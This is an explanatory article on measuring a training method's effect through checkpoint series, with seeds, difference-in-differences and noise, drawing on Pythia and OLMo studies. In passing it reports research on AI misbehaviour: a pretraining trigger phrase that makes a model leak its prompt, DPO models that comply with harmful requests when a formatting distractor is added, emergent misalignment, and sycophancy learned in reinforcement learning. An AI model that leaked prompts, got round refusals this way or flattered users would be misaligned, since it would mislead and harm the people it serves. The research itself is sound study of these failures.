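# Training checkpoints and developmental milestones as evidence for a training method's effect

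## What is a checkpoint, and what does a training experiment compare?

A training checkpoint is a saved copy of a neural network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, at one point in training. Developers usually save a series of checkpoints while training a language model. Researchers can run the same test on each one to see when an ability or habit appeared, how fast it grew and whether it lasted. Comparing these results across checkpoints for models trained with some method and matching models trained without it gives evidence about the method's effect. The method may be a new kind of training document, a data filter, a different reward, or anything else a developer can switch on or off.

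### Training in steps

A language model learns by predicting text, which it receives as tokens (words or pieces of words). Training proceeds in steps, and *GoCkpt* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes each step as having three parts. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of text with its current weights, and a loss function measures how far its predictions were from the actual next tokens. In the backward pass, the training program computes the gradient, which gives the effect that a small change in each weight would have on the loss. In the update, an algorithm called the optimizer moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the model processes the next batch with the new weights. The learning rate controls the size of these moves, and developers usually lower it towards the end of training.

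Large projects save checkpoints mainly so that when hardware fails, they lose only the training steps since the last save. Zhang and colleagues report that training OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion weights, took 33 days and needed more than 105 restarts, and that the longest stable stretch lasted 2.8 days.

To restart training properly, the program needs more than the weights. The common optimizer Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a checkpoint of a model with 166.7 billion weights, in which the weights and the two sets of averages take up 621 GiB each. The rest, about 0.04 GiB, consists of step counters, the position in the training data, the state of the random-number generator and some records of the run. Testing a model requires only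 the weights, so some teams save both a full version and a smaller one for evaluation. In *FlashNext-RL* (2026), the full version takes up 923 GB and the evaluation version about 225 GB. With a full checkpoint, other experimenters can also resume the run and change what comes next.

A checkpoint from the middle of a run differs from a model that finished training on the same number of tokens. *EvoLM* (2025) compared models trained from start to finish on 20 or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at the same counts from a 160-billion-token run. The checkpoints scored consistently lower on both general tasks and mathematics. A likely reason is that the learning rate in the longer run had not yet come down. Treated and control checkpoints therefore need to come from the same step of the same learning-rate schedule.

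### The usual stages

Developers train a modern assistant in stages, and each stage starts from the checkpoint the previous one produced. Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. In this stage, the model learns to predict the next token on a very large mixture of web pages, code and other text. Midtraining continues the same task on a smaller, more selective set of documents. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on demonstrations of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and the updates make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

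The open models in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) went through up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of midtraining and 50 or 100 billion of training on long documents. Supervised fine-tuning followed, then training on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning. The boundaries between stages are blurry. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that "midtraining" has no standard definition, and Olmo 3's midtraining data already include instructions and worked reasoning of the kind that later stages use.

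Most teams choose which stage of training to experiment on based on cost. Training the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, and about 47 of those days were spent on the stages before fine-tuning. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million. Few teams can afford to repeat the whole process three times with a method and three times without it. Many instead take one pretrained model and vary only a late stage, often with LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tuning, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

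### Arms, runs and seeds

A run is one complete training process, from a starting model to a final checkpoint. Runs in the treated arm receive the method, and runs in the control arm do not. Both arms should otherwise use the same starting model, number of steps, learning-rate schedule and remaining data.

What counts as a match depends on the claim. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained small models on chess games and withheld 90% of the training signal at positions where the player to move was in check. The moves stayed in the text, but the models received no correction at most of these positions. They needed more progress on the rest of the games before they could respond to a check reliably. To test whether any loss of training signal would have this effect, Marosi and Antal also removed an equal density of signal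 at random positions. This caused no delay, which ties the delay to the check positions in particular.

Runs with identical settings still come out differently because training involves chance. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices. In *PolyPythias* (2025), by van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, a new seed changes the initial weights and the composition of the batches. In fine-tuning, every run starts from the same original weights, and the seed controls less. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), it controls the starting values of the LoRA weights, the data order, and dropout (the random switching-off of units during training). A few papers use "seed" for something else. For example, the three seeds in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) select test passages and don't change the model's initial weights.

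A training method is applied to a whole run, so the run is the unit of replication. *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* (Reynolds, 2026) defines the experimental unit in animal research as the smallest entity that can independently receive a treatment. If six mice each receive one of two drugs and the laboratory takes three samples from every mouse, the sample size is six. Treating the 18 samples as independent is pseudo-replication, which inflates the sample size and produces false positives.

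Test questions and checkpoints are repeated measurements of one training run, just as the three samples are repeated measurements of one mouse. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) treats evaluation prompts this way within one trained model. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) applies the same rule with five seeds per arm. It averages over the prompts within each seed and computes its standard error from the five resulting differences.

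Runs that branch from one pretrained model share that model's peculiarities. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) calls such runs conditionally independent, meaning independent once the starting model is fixed. Three fine-tuning runs per arm can therefore support a conclusion about one base model, but a claim about base models in general requires testing several base models.

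### Notation and an example

Let y(a, r, t) be the score of run r in arm a at step t. Here a is either "treated" or "control", r numbers the runs within an arm, and t counts steps up to the last one, T. A run's trajectory is the list of its scores at the steps where a checkpoint exists. With n runs in each arm, the endpoint comparison is the difference between the arm means at the last step:

D(T) = (1/n) Σᵣ y(treated, r, T) − (1/n) Σᵣ y(control, r, T)

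The same formula with an earlier t gives D(t), the difference at that checkpoint.

A milestone is a defined event in a trajectory, such as the first checkpoint at which a score passes a set level. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a milestone called the point of emergence, the first step at which a model ranks the correct next token highest. Because only saved checkpoints can be examined, the paper places this step halfway between the first checkpoint with the right answer and the one before it. Some of the paper's smallest models do not reach the milestone before training ends.

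Now take an invented experiment. A team wants a model to admit uncertainty more often. It fine-tunes one base model six times for 1,000 steps, with six different seeds, and assigns the method at random to three of the runs. After training, each model answers the same 500 questions, and the measure is the share of answers in which the model admits uncertainty. Nobody wants to read 3,000 answers, so the team uses a language model as judge: a second model reads each answer against written instructions and returns a verdict. (Judges are also common in work on emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. A model trained to write insecure code may, for instance, turn hostile in conversations that have nothing to do with code.)

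The control runs finish at 22%, 25% and 28%, and the treated runs finish at 34%, 37% and 40%. The means are 25% and 37%, so the difference, D(T), is 12 percentage points.

That is fair evidence that the method raised the measure by the end of training. Every treated run finished above every control run. There are 20 ways to pick three runs out of six, so if the method did nothing, random assignment would put the three highest scores in the treated arm only one time in 20. The size of the effect is much less certain. A conventional 95% interval from the six runs goes from about 5 to 19 points. The measure is also crude, since a model that hedged on easy questions too would score well.

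The team knows very little about how the gap developed during training. D(0) is zero because all six runs began from the same base model, and D(1,000) is 12, but any curve could join those two points. The treated runs may have reached 37% in the first 50 steps and stayed there, or gained steadily and still been rising when training stopped. Or both arms may have been at 37% halfway through, after which the control runs fell back. In that case, the method preserved a habit that ordinary training had already produced. The final scores also provide no evidence of how another training stage would change the gap.

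If the team had saved a checkpoint at the start and every 50 steps after that, it would have 21 checkpoints per run and 126 in all. It could then compute D(t) at each saved step, but it would still have six runs.

### Where checkpoint series come from

Some checkpoint series come from a team's own experiment. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) scored a midtrained model and its counterpart without midtraining after fine-tuning and again at steps 10, 15 and 20 of reinforcement learning. On a test of repairing real software, the midtrained model started about two points ahead and kept that lead at every checkpoint. Because the experiment used one seed and ran for 20 steps, the paper concludes only that the advantage survives the start of reinforcement learning.

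Some checkpoints are public. The best-known suite is Pythia, which Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built for studies of this kind. It has 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights. Each size has two models, one trained on a standard text collection and one on the same collection without near-duplicates. Every model has 154 checkpoints: one before training, ten at the powers of two from step 1 to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so the later checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart, and the series misses anything that appears and disappears between two of them.

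Newer releases cover more stages of training. Olmo 3 includes checkpoints from every stage, and *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) provides 380 checkpoints for six models, from pretraining through reinforcement learning.

The original Pythia has only one run for each size and data set, so it can't be used to measure how much runs vary. Van der Wal and colleagues partly addressed this by training nine more runs with new seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, which added about 7,000 checkpoints.

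Public suites rarely include a treated arm, but researchers can add one. Biderman and colleagues took Pythia checkpoints from 21 billion tokens before the end of training, along with their optimizer states, and resumed training on the same data in the same order, but with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. The original runs served as controls. At all four sizes they tried, the retrained model favoured the stereotyped pronoun less often on a test that links pronouns to occupations, and the largest came to favour the opposite pronoun. With one run per arm at each size, no single comparison can rule out chance, but chance is a less likely explanation because the results went in the same direction at all four sizes.

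## What can checkpoints show that two finished models cannot?

In the invented experiment on admitting uncertainty, the treated runs ended at 37% and the control runs at 25%. The first two tables below show different histories that lead to those scores at step 1,000. The other two show patterns that an endpoint comparison would also miss. Each value is the average of an arm's runs, and the tables leave out noise.

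### Four patterns

In the simplest pattern, the method opens a gap early and the gap stays.

| Step | 0 | 250 | 500 | 750 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated (%) | 20 | 32 | 36 | 37 | 37 |
| Control (%) | 20 | 22 | 24 | 25 | 25 |
| Difference | 0 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Both arms have levelled off, so more training of the same kind would probably leave the gap at about 12 points. A different training stage afterwards could still remove it.

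A method can also make a model learn faster without changing its final performance. Here the control runs need twice as many steps as the treated runs to reach any given level.

| Step | 0 | 250 | 500 | 750 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated (%) | 20 | 22 | 25 | 31 | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| Control (%) | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 25 | 31 | 37 |
| Difference | 0 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 12 | 6 | 0 |

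A team that stopped at step 1,000 would find the same 12 points as before. Its checkpoints would show the control runs still rising, which suggests that they might catch up but wouldn't prove it. To find out, the team would need longer runs, with a learning-rate schedule planned for the longer length. A method that only saves time is still worth having if computing power is scarce.

The next method has an effect that later training undoes.

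| Step | 0 | 250 | 500 | 750 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated (%) | 20 | 34 | 31 | 27 | 25 |
| Control (%) | 20 | 21 | 23 | 24 | 25 |
| Difference | 0 | 13 | 8 | 3 | 0 |

Comparing only the finished models shows no difference, so the team might wrongly conclude that the method never worked. The difference in the table on speed also ends at zero, but that is because the control runs catch up, whereas here the treated runs fall back to the control runs' level. A team that wants to keep the effect would need to know which one happened.

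Finally, a method's side effect may appear after its intended effect. Suppose the team also measures how often the model declines to answer easy questions. This table gives only the differences between the arms, in percentage points.

| Step | 0 | 250 | 500 | 750 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits uncertainty | 0 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Declines easy questions | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 9 |

In the finished models, the two effects seem inseparable. The checkpoints show that the team could have had the whole benefit at step 500 with almost none of the downside. They don't show that the first change caused the second, since both could follow separately from the same training data. Timing also matters for emergent misalignment, where broad misbehaviour doesn't have to appear at the same step as the narrow habit in the training examples.

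### Difference-in-differences

In these tables both arms start at the same level, so the gap at any checkpoint estimates the effect. Arms can start at different levels if a team applies its method partway through separate pretraining runs that have already drifted apart. Suppose the treated runs average 20% at the last checkpoint before treatment and 37% at the end, while the control runs go from 24% to 29%. The final gap is 8 points.

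That figure doesn't account for the treated runs starting 4 points behind. Difference-in-differences, a technique from econometrics, compares changes instead of levels. The treated runs gained 37 − 20 = 17 points, and the control runs gained 29 − 24 = 5. If the treated runs would also have gained 5 points without the training method, they would have finished at 25%. They finished at 37%, so the estimated effect is 12 points.

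Write ȳ for the mean score of an arm and s for the last checkpoint before treatment. The estimate at a later step t is then:

effect(t) = [ȳ(treated, t) − ȳ(treated, s)] − [ȳ(control, t) − ȳ(control, s)] = D(t) − D(s)

In the example, D(t) is 8 and D(s) is −4. A team with a series of checkpoints can repeat the calculation at every step after s to get a curve of effects.

The estimate depends on two assumptions. The first, called parallel trends, is that the average scores of the two arms would have changed by the same amount without the method. The second is that the method has no effect before treatment begins, so it does not affect the scores at s.

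If runs are randomly assigned to arms, the parallel trends assumption holds on average across all possible assignments. With three runs per arm, however, the runs in one arm may still have been about to improve faster by chance. Without random assignment, as in a comparison of two developers' public models, nothing guarantees the assumption, but earlier checkpoints offer a partial check. If the arms moved in parallel for some time before s, they are more likely to have continued to do so, although a different learning-rate schedule or a score close to 100% could still make them diverge later.

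Even with random assignment, the team has to check that s comes before the first treated batch, that the arms had the same settings until then, and that no copies of the treatment documents reached the treated runs earlier. These checks are easy if all runs branch from one checkpoint, because both arms are then the same model at s.

With random assignment, the plain final gap is also correct on average. Subtracting the baseline can make the estimate more precise, but it does not always do so. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) derive the condition in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*. Suppose each arm has n independent units whose scores have variance σ² both before and after treatment, and let ρ be the correlation between a unit's two scores. The plain difference has variance 2σ²/n, and difference-in-differences has variance 4σ²(1 − ρ)/n, which is smaller only when ρ is above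 0.5. At a correlation of 0.9, difference-in-differences has one fifth the variance of the plain difference. At 0.2, its variance is 60% larger, because a baseline that barely predicts the later score mostly adds noise.

### A study of memorisation

Lesci and colleagues used this design to measure memorisation, which they define as how much training on a text changes a model's ability to predict it. Once a model has trained on a text, researchers can't observe how well it would have predicted the text without that training. Some earlier researchers dealt with this by training many models with and without the text and averaging the results. That takes a lot of compute, and the average describes an architecture rather than any particular model. Others counted a text as memorised if the model could continue it word for word from its opening. This assumes that the model could not have done so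 without training on the text, which is reasonable for a long and unusual string but not for a short or predictable one.

Here the treatment acts on individual texts rather than a whole run. Each text receives it at the step when the model trains on its batch, and shuffling the data serves as random assignment. The units of analysis can therefore be texts within a single run, but the result then describes only the model from that run.

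The study used the eight Pythia models whose training data had no near-duplicates. This matters for the assumption about timing, because an earlier copy of a text would be an earlier treatment. The treated units were training sequences of 2,049 tokens, and the controls were held-out sequences that the model never trained on. Because these checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, Lesci and colleagues grouped the sequences from each interval as if the model had seen them all at once. They sampled 100 sequences per group, ten from each of ten batches. They scored all 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones at 96 checkpoints, from step 0 to step 95,000, near the end of the first pass through the data. Econometricians call such repeated measurements of the same units a panel.

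The score was the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the sequence. Let Y(g, c) be the mean score at checkpoint c for the group that the model trained on at step g, and write g − 1 for the last checkpoint before that. The estimated memorisation is:

effect(g, c) = [Y(g, c) − Y(g, g − 1)] − [Y(held-out, c) − Y(held-out, g − 1)]

Subtracting the held-out change is necessary because a model gets better at predicting all text as it trains. Subtracting each group's earlier score removes differences in difficulty, so the held-out texts can be harder than the training texts as long as both would improve at the same rate.

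The immediate effect of training on a group was larger early in the run than late, and it rose and fell with the learning rate. More of the effect lasted in larger models, while the smallest, with 70 million weights, showed no detectable effect beyond the immediate one. On average, the remaining effect levelled off about 25,000 steps after training on the group. By step 95,000, the effect on many groups was no longer statistically significant, and it was largest for the groups used most recently in training.

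Lesci and colleagues suggest that large updates early in training overwrite what the model has just stored, while small updates near the end leave it in place. But they did not train models with other learning rate schedules, and in these runs the learning rate changes with a text's position in the training order, so they can't separate the two effects. With 100 sequences per group, they may also have missed small lasting effects. Biderman and colleagues had found that position did not influence memorisation in the same models, and Lesci and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different measures and statistics.

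The pattern was similar enough across sizes that results from the 410-million-weight model helped to predict those for the 12-billion-weight model. Lesci and colleagues conclude that developers who need to train on a text but don't want the model to memorise it should put it in early batches. A comparison at step 95,000 alone would have shown that early texts leave little trace, but not that the model had memorised and then forgotten them.

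### Several treatments in one run

If single texts can serve as treatments, one training run can include several experiments. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) combined ten experiments in one pretraining run. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights, from the openly documented OLMo 2 family, on 210 billion tokens and altered 1.8% of the data. They inserted facts about invented entities for one experiment, answers to benchmark questions for another, and, for a third, a trigger phrase that makes the model leak its prompt. The control was the original OLMo 2 model, which was trained on the same data in the same order, apart from the alterations. They also trained models of three other sizes, up to 2.7 billion weights, on the altered data.

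In the experiment on benchmark answers, intermediate checkpoints showed that the model had forgotten a substantial part of the contamination by the end of training. Its final accuracy was still about one percentage point too high on questions whose answers had appeared four times in the training data, and 19 points too high on questions whose answers had appeared 144 times. Bordt and Pawelczyk also followed individual batches of ordinary data. The model became much better at predicting a batch right after training on it, then lost much of that gain.

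The experiment on invented facts used checkpoints to adjust the treatment during training. Every 1,000 steps, a program measured the likelihood the model assigned to the facts, then raised or lowered the number of future insertions to keep that likelihood near a target. The final likelihood was 0.05, against a target of 0.08, and the model answered 25% of the questions about the facts correctly. This method is good for finding out how much exposure a fact needs, but it makes results harder to compare by dose, because the dose depends on the model's progress.

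Experiments that share a training run may interfere with one another. For example, if the benchmark answers also improved the model's mathematics, researchers could not attribute the whole improvement to the mathematics experiment. Bordt and Pawelczyk call a set of experiments independent if the probability distribution of each outcome does not depend on which of the other experiments take place. To test this before a full run, they train an existing checkpoint for a few steps on a mix that contains about 1% data from one experiment, then measure the outcomes of all the experiments. They repeat this for each experiment. The results form a grid, where a large value off the diagonal means that one experiment's data changed another's outcome. A last row gives the outcomes when the mix includes the data from all the experiments.

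They first tried the test on benchmarks they expected to overlap. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points, so the test can detect interference. They found no significant interference among their own ten experiments, although the method did not suit one of them. General performance also barely changed, with the original model scoring 55.51% on 10,000 held-out benchmark questions and the altered one 55.15%.

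That is decent evidence for these ten experiments. But training for a few steps from one checkpoint can't reveal interference that builds up slowly, and a significance test may miss small interactions. Bordt and Pawelczyk expect problems when an experiment changes a large share of the data or when two experiments target similar behaviour. A shared run also has only one seed, so running ten experiments in it doesn't replicate any of them.

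### Finding the stage that caused a change

Checkpoints saved between training stages can narrow down where an unwanted behaviour came from. OLMo 2 has public checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. Xiao and Aranguri (2026) compared the two in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, work they did for the interpretability company Goodfire. They found that the DPO model sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless formatting instruction, which they call a distractor.

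Goodfire's web version, *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, gives the example of a request for a message that spreads false information about a competitor, with the distractor "no more than 50 words". Over 100 attempts each, the SFT model never complied, with or without the distractor. The DPO model complied 95% of the time with the distractor and never without it. The effect was much weaker for most prompts. Across 120 prompts with distractors, the 7-billion-parameter DPO model gave harmful answers about 7.6% of the time, and the SFT model almost never did. The 32-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers 25% of the time after DPO.

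A safety test without distractors would have missed the behaviour in both checkpoints. With distractors, comparing the two checkpoints shows that the change happened during DPO, but that stage used 378,341 preference pairs, any of which could be responsible. Intermediate checkpoints suggest that compliance grew gradually during DPO, though that check used only ten prompts.

To find the responsible pairs, Xiao and Aranguri compared activations, the internal values a model computes as it processes text. They took 150 prompts on which the two checkpoints behaved differently, ran both checkpoints' answers through the SFT model, and recorded the average difference in activations. For every training pair, they computed the same kind of difference between the accepted and rejected answers, then ranked the pairs by how closely the two differences pointed in the same direction. In many of the top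 pairs, the accepted answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected answer refused. An automatic process had produced the pairs by having 20 language models write answers and GPT-4o grade them, with the highest-graded answer becoming the accepted one.

A ranking like this is only correlational, so Xiao and Aranguri reran DPO from the SFT checkpoint with altered data. As controls, they reran it with the original data and with the same alterations made to randomly chosen pairs.

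| Change to 30,000 preference pairs | Harmful answers, top-ranked pairs | Harmful answers, random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.63% | 7.63% |
| Remove the pairs | 2.86% | 6.67% |
| Swap accepted and rejected answers | 1.66% | 4.96% |

Swapping cut the rate by 78% overall, but not all of that reduction was due to the choice of pairs, because swapping random pairs already lowered the rate to 4.96%. Swapping also lowered the model's score on a mathematics test by about four points, whichever pairs were swapped, while removal caused no such drop.

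The paper's confidence intervals cover variation among prompts but not among repeated training runs. The other random removals give a rough idea of how much runs vary. The rate was 6.78% after removing 3,000 random pairs and 8.18% after removing 12,000. These runs should hardly differ, yet the 1.4-point spread is well above the stated margins of about half a point. The 3.8-point gap between targeted and random removal is larger still, so there is good evidence that the top-ranked pairs contributed to the behaviour. The evidence that the method ranks pairs well is weaker. Two rival methods did better when only 3,000 pairs were removed, and swapping the top 12,000 pairs left more harmful answers (6.33%) than swapping 12,000 random ones (5.16%).

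Xiao and Aranguri reached their lowest rate, 1.17%, by dropping every pair that involved any of four source models, out of 20 in total. Those four generated the accepted answer in more than 92,000 pairs, and the paper does not report a comparison with removing that many pairs at random.

The 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 showed a related change. It gave harmful answers to a group of role-play prompts 39.3% of the time before DPO and 70.0% after. Ai2 (2026), the institute that develops the OLMo models, describes a later project in which Goodfire traced part of a rise in harmful compliance to individual preference pairs. Goodfire also found that preference training had made Olmo more willing to write stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a change that researchers would be unlikely to test for. Goodfire could do this work because Ai2 publishes the data, recipes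 and checkpoint for each stage, so an outside team can change one component and compare the result with the official model.

### Accounting for change between two checkpoints

Reinforcement learning has no preference pairs to inspect. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) uses the Price equation to account for the change between two checkpoints. George Price devised the equation in 1970 to describe how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next.

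Let s be a score for some trait of an answer, such as 1 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 if not. Let T be the average score over the model's answers. An update makes some answers more likely and others less, and ω is the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one. With all averages taken over the old model's answers, the change in T is:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

The equation follows from the definitions. Weighting the old answers by ω converts an average under the old model into one under the new model, so the new trait level is E[ω(s + Δs)]. Subtracting the old level, E[s], leaves E[ωs] − E[s] plus the final term, E[ωΔs]. Since ω averages 1, E[ωs] − E[s] is the covariance of ω and s.

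The covariance, called the selection term, is positive when the update favours answers that have the trait. Suppose a model has four equally likely answers and two of them agree with the user. An update raises the probability of each of those two from 25% to 35% and lowers each of the others to 15%. The ratios of new to old probability are 1.4 and 0.6, E[ωs] is 0.7, and the covariance is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, which matches the rise in agreement from 50% to 70%. The last term, called transmission, covers changes in a given answer's score. It is zero for any trait that depends only on the text. It may be nonzero for a trait inside the model, such as an activation pattern, because training can change how the model represents the same text.

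Soubki and colleagues tested the accounting on a small language model that learned to answer multiple-choice arithmetic questions. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Except in a control arm, each question came with a hint from the user, which was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the arm. Each arm had three seeds, matched so that the same questions appeared across arms. To measure sycophancy, they compared how often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested that answer versus a different wrong one.

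After 100 updates, the models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in the test. The models in the other arms, including the control, hardly followed hints. With four options, a hint that is right a quarter of the time is no better than chance, but one that is right half the time is informative. Following hints was therefore a shortcut to higher reward in some arms, even though following them was not itself rewarded. The equation's estimates, summed over the run, came within 0.033 of the measured change in every arm.

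Because the equation is true by definition, that agreement confirms only that a modest sample of answers is enough to estimate the terms. The evidence that reliable hints cause sycophancy comes from the comparison between arms. Soubki and colleagues likewise describe the equation as a way to account for changes that have already happened, not to forecast new ones.

A second experiment, also with three seeds, tracked a model's internal features as it trained on school mathematics problems. The researchers updated only the layers after the one they measured, which forced the transmission term to zero. Features associated with correct answers at the start generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers became less active. Most of this change happened within the first three to five updates, while accuracy on the training questions kept improving after that. The untargeted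 changes were therefore almost complete before the intended one, the reverse of the order in the invented table. A team that waits until performance levels off to test for side effects may start too late.

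## How much do runs of the same method differ along the way?

The tables in the last section left out noise. Scores in real runs fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next, and two control runs can be several points apart at the same step just because they have different seeds. A team needs to know how large these ordinary differences are before it credits a gap to its method.

### Three sources of variation

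Suppose a control run in the experiment on admitting uncertainty scores 25% at step 500. Another run of the same method could easily score 22% or 28% at that step.

One reason is answer noise, which comes from judging a model on a limited number of answers. The score could have been different if the team had chosen 500 other questions, or if the model had answered the same questions again, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. If the true rate is 30%, a score from 500 independent answers has a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 500), or about 2 percentage points. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) measured the part due to random word choice alone by testing the same saved models three times on competition mathematics, with 32 answers per problem each time. The standard deviation was 0.2 to 0.8 points on a set of 83 problems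 and 0.7 to 1.2 points on a set of 30.

Checkpoint noise is variation between nearby checkpoints of one run that doesn't reflect lasting change. Each update follows the gradient of a single batch, so it moves the weights partly in directions that help only on that batch. If two answers have nearly equal probability, one update can change which is more likely, and a later update can change it back.

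Between-run variation is the difference among runs that are identical except for their seed. It can last until the end of training, and estimating its size requires more than one run.

Adding questions reduces only answer noise. Averaging the scores of neighbouring checkpoints reduces both answer noise and checkpoint noise. Reducing between-run variation requires more runs, which take the most compute to add.

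### Noise between checkpoints

Developers often choose training data by training small models on several candidate datasets and assuming that large models would rank the datasets the same way. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, studied which benchmarks are reliable enough for this. They define a benchmark's noise as the relative standard deviation of a run's last n checkpoints. If those checkpoints score m₁ to mₙ, with mean m̄, then:

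noise = √[Σᵢ (mᵢ − m̄)² / (n − 1)] / m̄

Signal is the spread among different models that had similar amounts of training compute. It is the largest difference between the final scores of any two of them, divided by the mean score of all the models:

signal = maxⱼ,ₖ |mⱼ − mₖ| / m̄

Suppose models trained on different datasets score between 30% and 36%, with a mean of 33%. The signal is 6/33, or 0.18. If the last checkpoints of one run also average 33%, with a standard deviation of 0.66 points, the noise is 0.66/33, or 0.02, and the signal-to-noise ratio is about 9.

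In models with about 1 billion weights, ARC-Challenge scores varied by 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints. Two teams that tested the same run at slightly different steps could therefore get scores more than a point apart.

The last checkpoints of one run are cheap to test, whereas measuring between-run variation means training many models. To see whether the cheap measure is a good guide to the expensive one, Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models with 1 billion weights. Ten differed only in their initial weights and ten only in the order of their data. They tested about 3,200 checkpoints of these models and computed three other measures of noise for each benchmark. Two were the standard deviations across the ten initialisations and across the ten data orders, after averaging the last 20 checkpoints of each run. The other, total variation, covers a whole run. With U(t) as the score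 at checkpoint t and T as the number of checkpoints, it is:

total variation = (1/T) Σₜ |U(t) − U(t − 1)| − (1/T) [U(T) − U(0)]

A curve that only rises has a total variation of zero, and every temporary drop adds to it.

All three measures were closely related to noise over the final checkpoints. R², the share of the variance in one quantity that a straight-line fit on another accounts for, was 0.82 for initialisation, 0.86 for data order and 0.95 for total variation. Heineman and colleagues therefore use the final checkpoints as their standard measure of noise.

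These correlations across benchmarks show that benchmarks whose scores fluctuate more late in training also tend to vary more between seeds. They don't show that the two kinds of variation are equally large. R² would be 1 even if seeds varied exactly three times as much as checkpoints on every benchmark. A team can use checkpoint noise to choose among benchmarks, but it can't substitute that noise for between-run variation when calculating a standard error. The experiment covered only pretraining and benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and code, so the relationship may not hold for a behaviour such as admitting uncertainty after fine-tuning.

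The signal-to-noise ratio helped predict which benchmarks are useful. Heineman and colleagues checked how often small models ranked a pair of datasets, drawn from 25, in the same order as 1-billion-parameter models did. The ratio accounted for 63% of the variation in this agreement rate across benchmarks, while signal or noise alone accounted for little. Averaging the last few checkpoints of both the small and large models raised agreement on the 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3%, although most individual benchmarks changed by less than a percentage point.

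A bigger test does not necessarily have less checkpoint noise. In one comparison, a set of about 30,000 machine-written questions had the most checkpoint noise, more than a set of only 300 questions from ARC-Easy. Changing the measure from accuracy to bits per byte helped more. Bits per byte measures how low a probability the model assigns to the correct answer, relative to the answer's length, and it changes only slightly when a small change in the model flips an answer from right to wrong. Using it raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of programming problems. The drawback is that a probability is further from what users see than a right or wrong answer is.

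Ai2 used the ratio to choose benchmarks for Olmo 3. It tested the last 50 checkpoints of the 13-billion-weight OLMo 2 and ten outside models with similar training compute. It then dropped BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because models tended to swing between favouring one answer and the other. It also replaced samples of 1,000 questions with full test sets where these existed. For midtraining, Ai2 repeated the analysis on checkpoints from five preliminary runs. As a result, it removed CruxEval, which tests whether a model can predict a program's inputs and outputs, from the average coding score. Ai2 still considered that ability worth measuring, but including the benchmark would have made the average too noisy.

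### Differences between seeds

PolyPythias covers ten runs at each of five sizes, counting the original Pythia runs. Van der Wal and colleagues found that runs of the same size mostly followed similar curves. The exceptions were seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million weights, whose final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the mean for their size. These were the only runs with spikes in their training loss.

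Three runs picked at random from those ten would have a 53% chance of including at least one of the two outliers. A small experiment with three runs per arm could therefore make a method look harmful because one treated run happened to go wrong.

Van der Wal and colleagues looked for early signs of trouble by computing statistics of the weights, such as their average size and spread, at every checkpoint. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which sorted the checkpoints into five states. Stable runs passed through the states in order, though seeds can reach a milestone such as a change of state at different steps. The two outliers skipped a state and later returned to an earlier one, and they departed from the usual sequence long before their accuracy dropped. This isn't yet a practical warning system, because reliable predictions of final accuracy needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000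 training steps.

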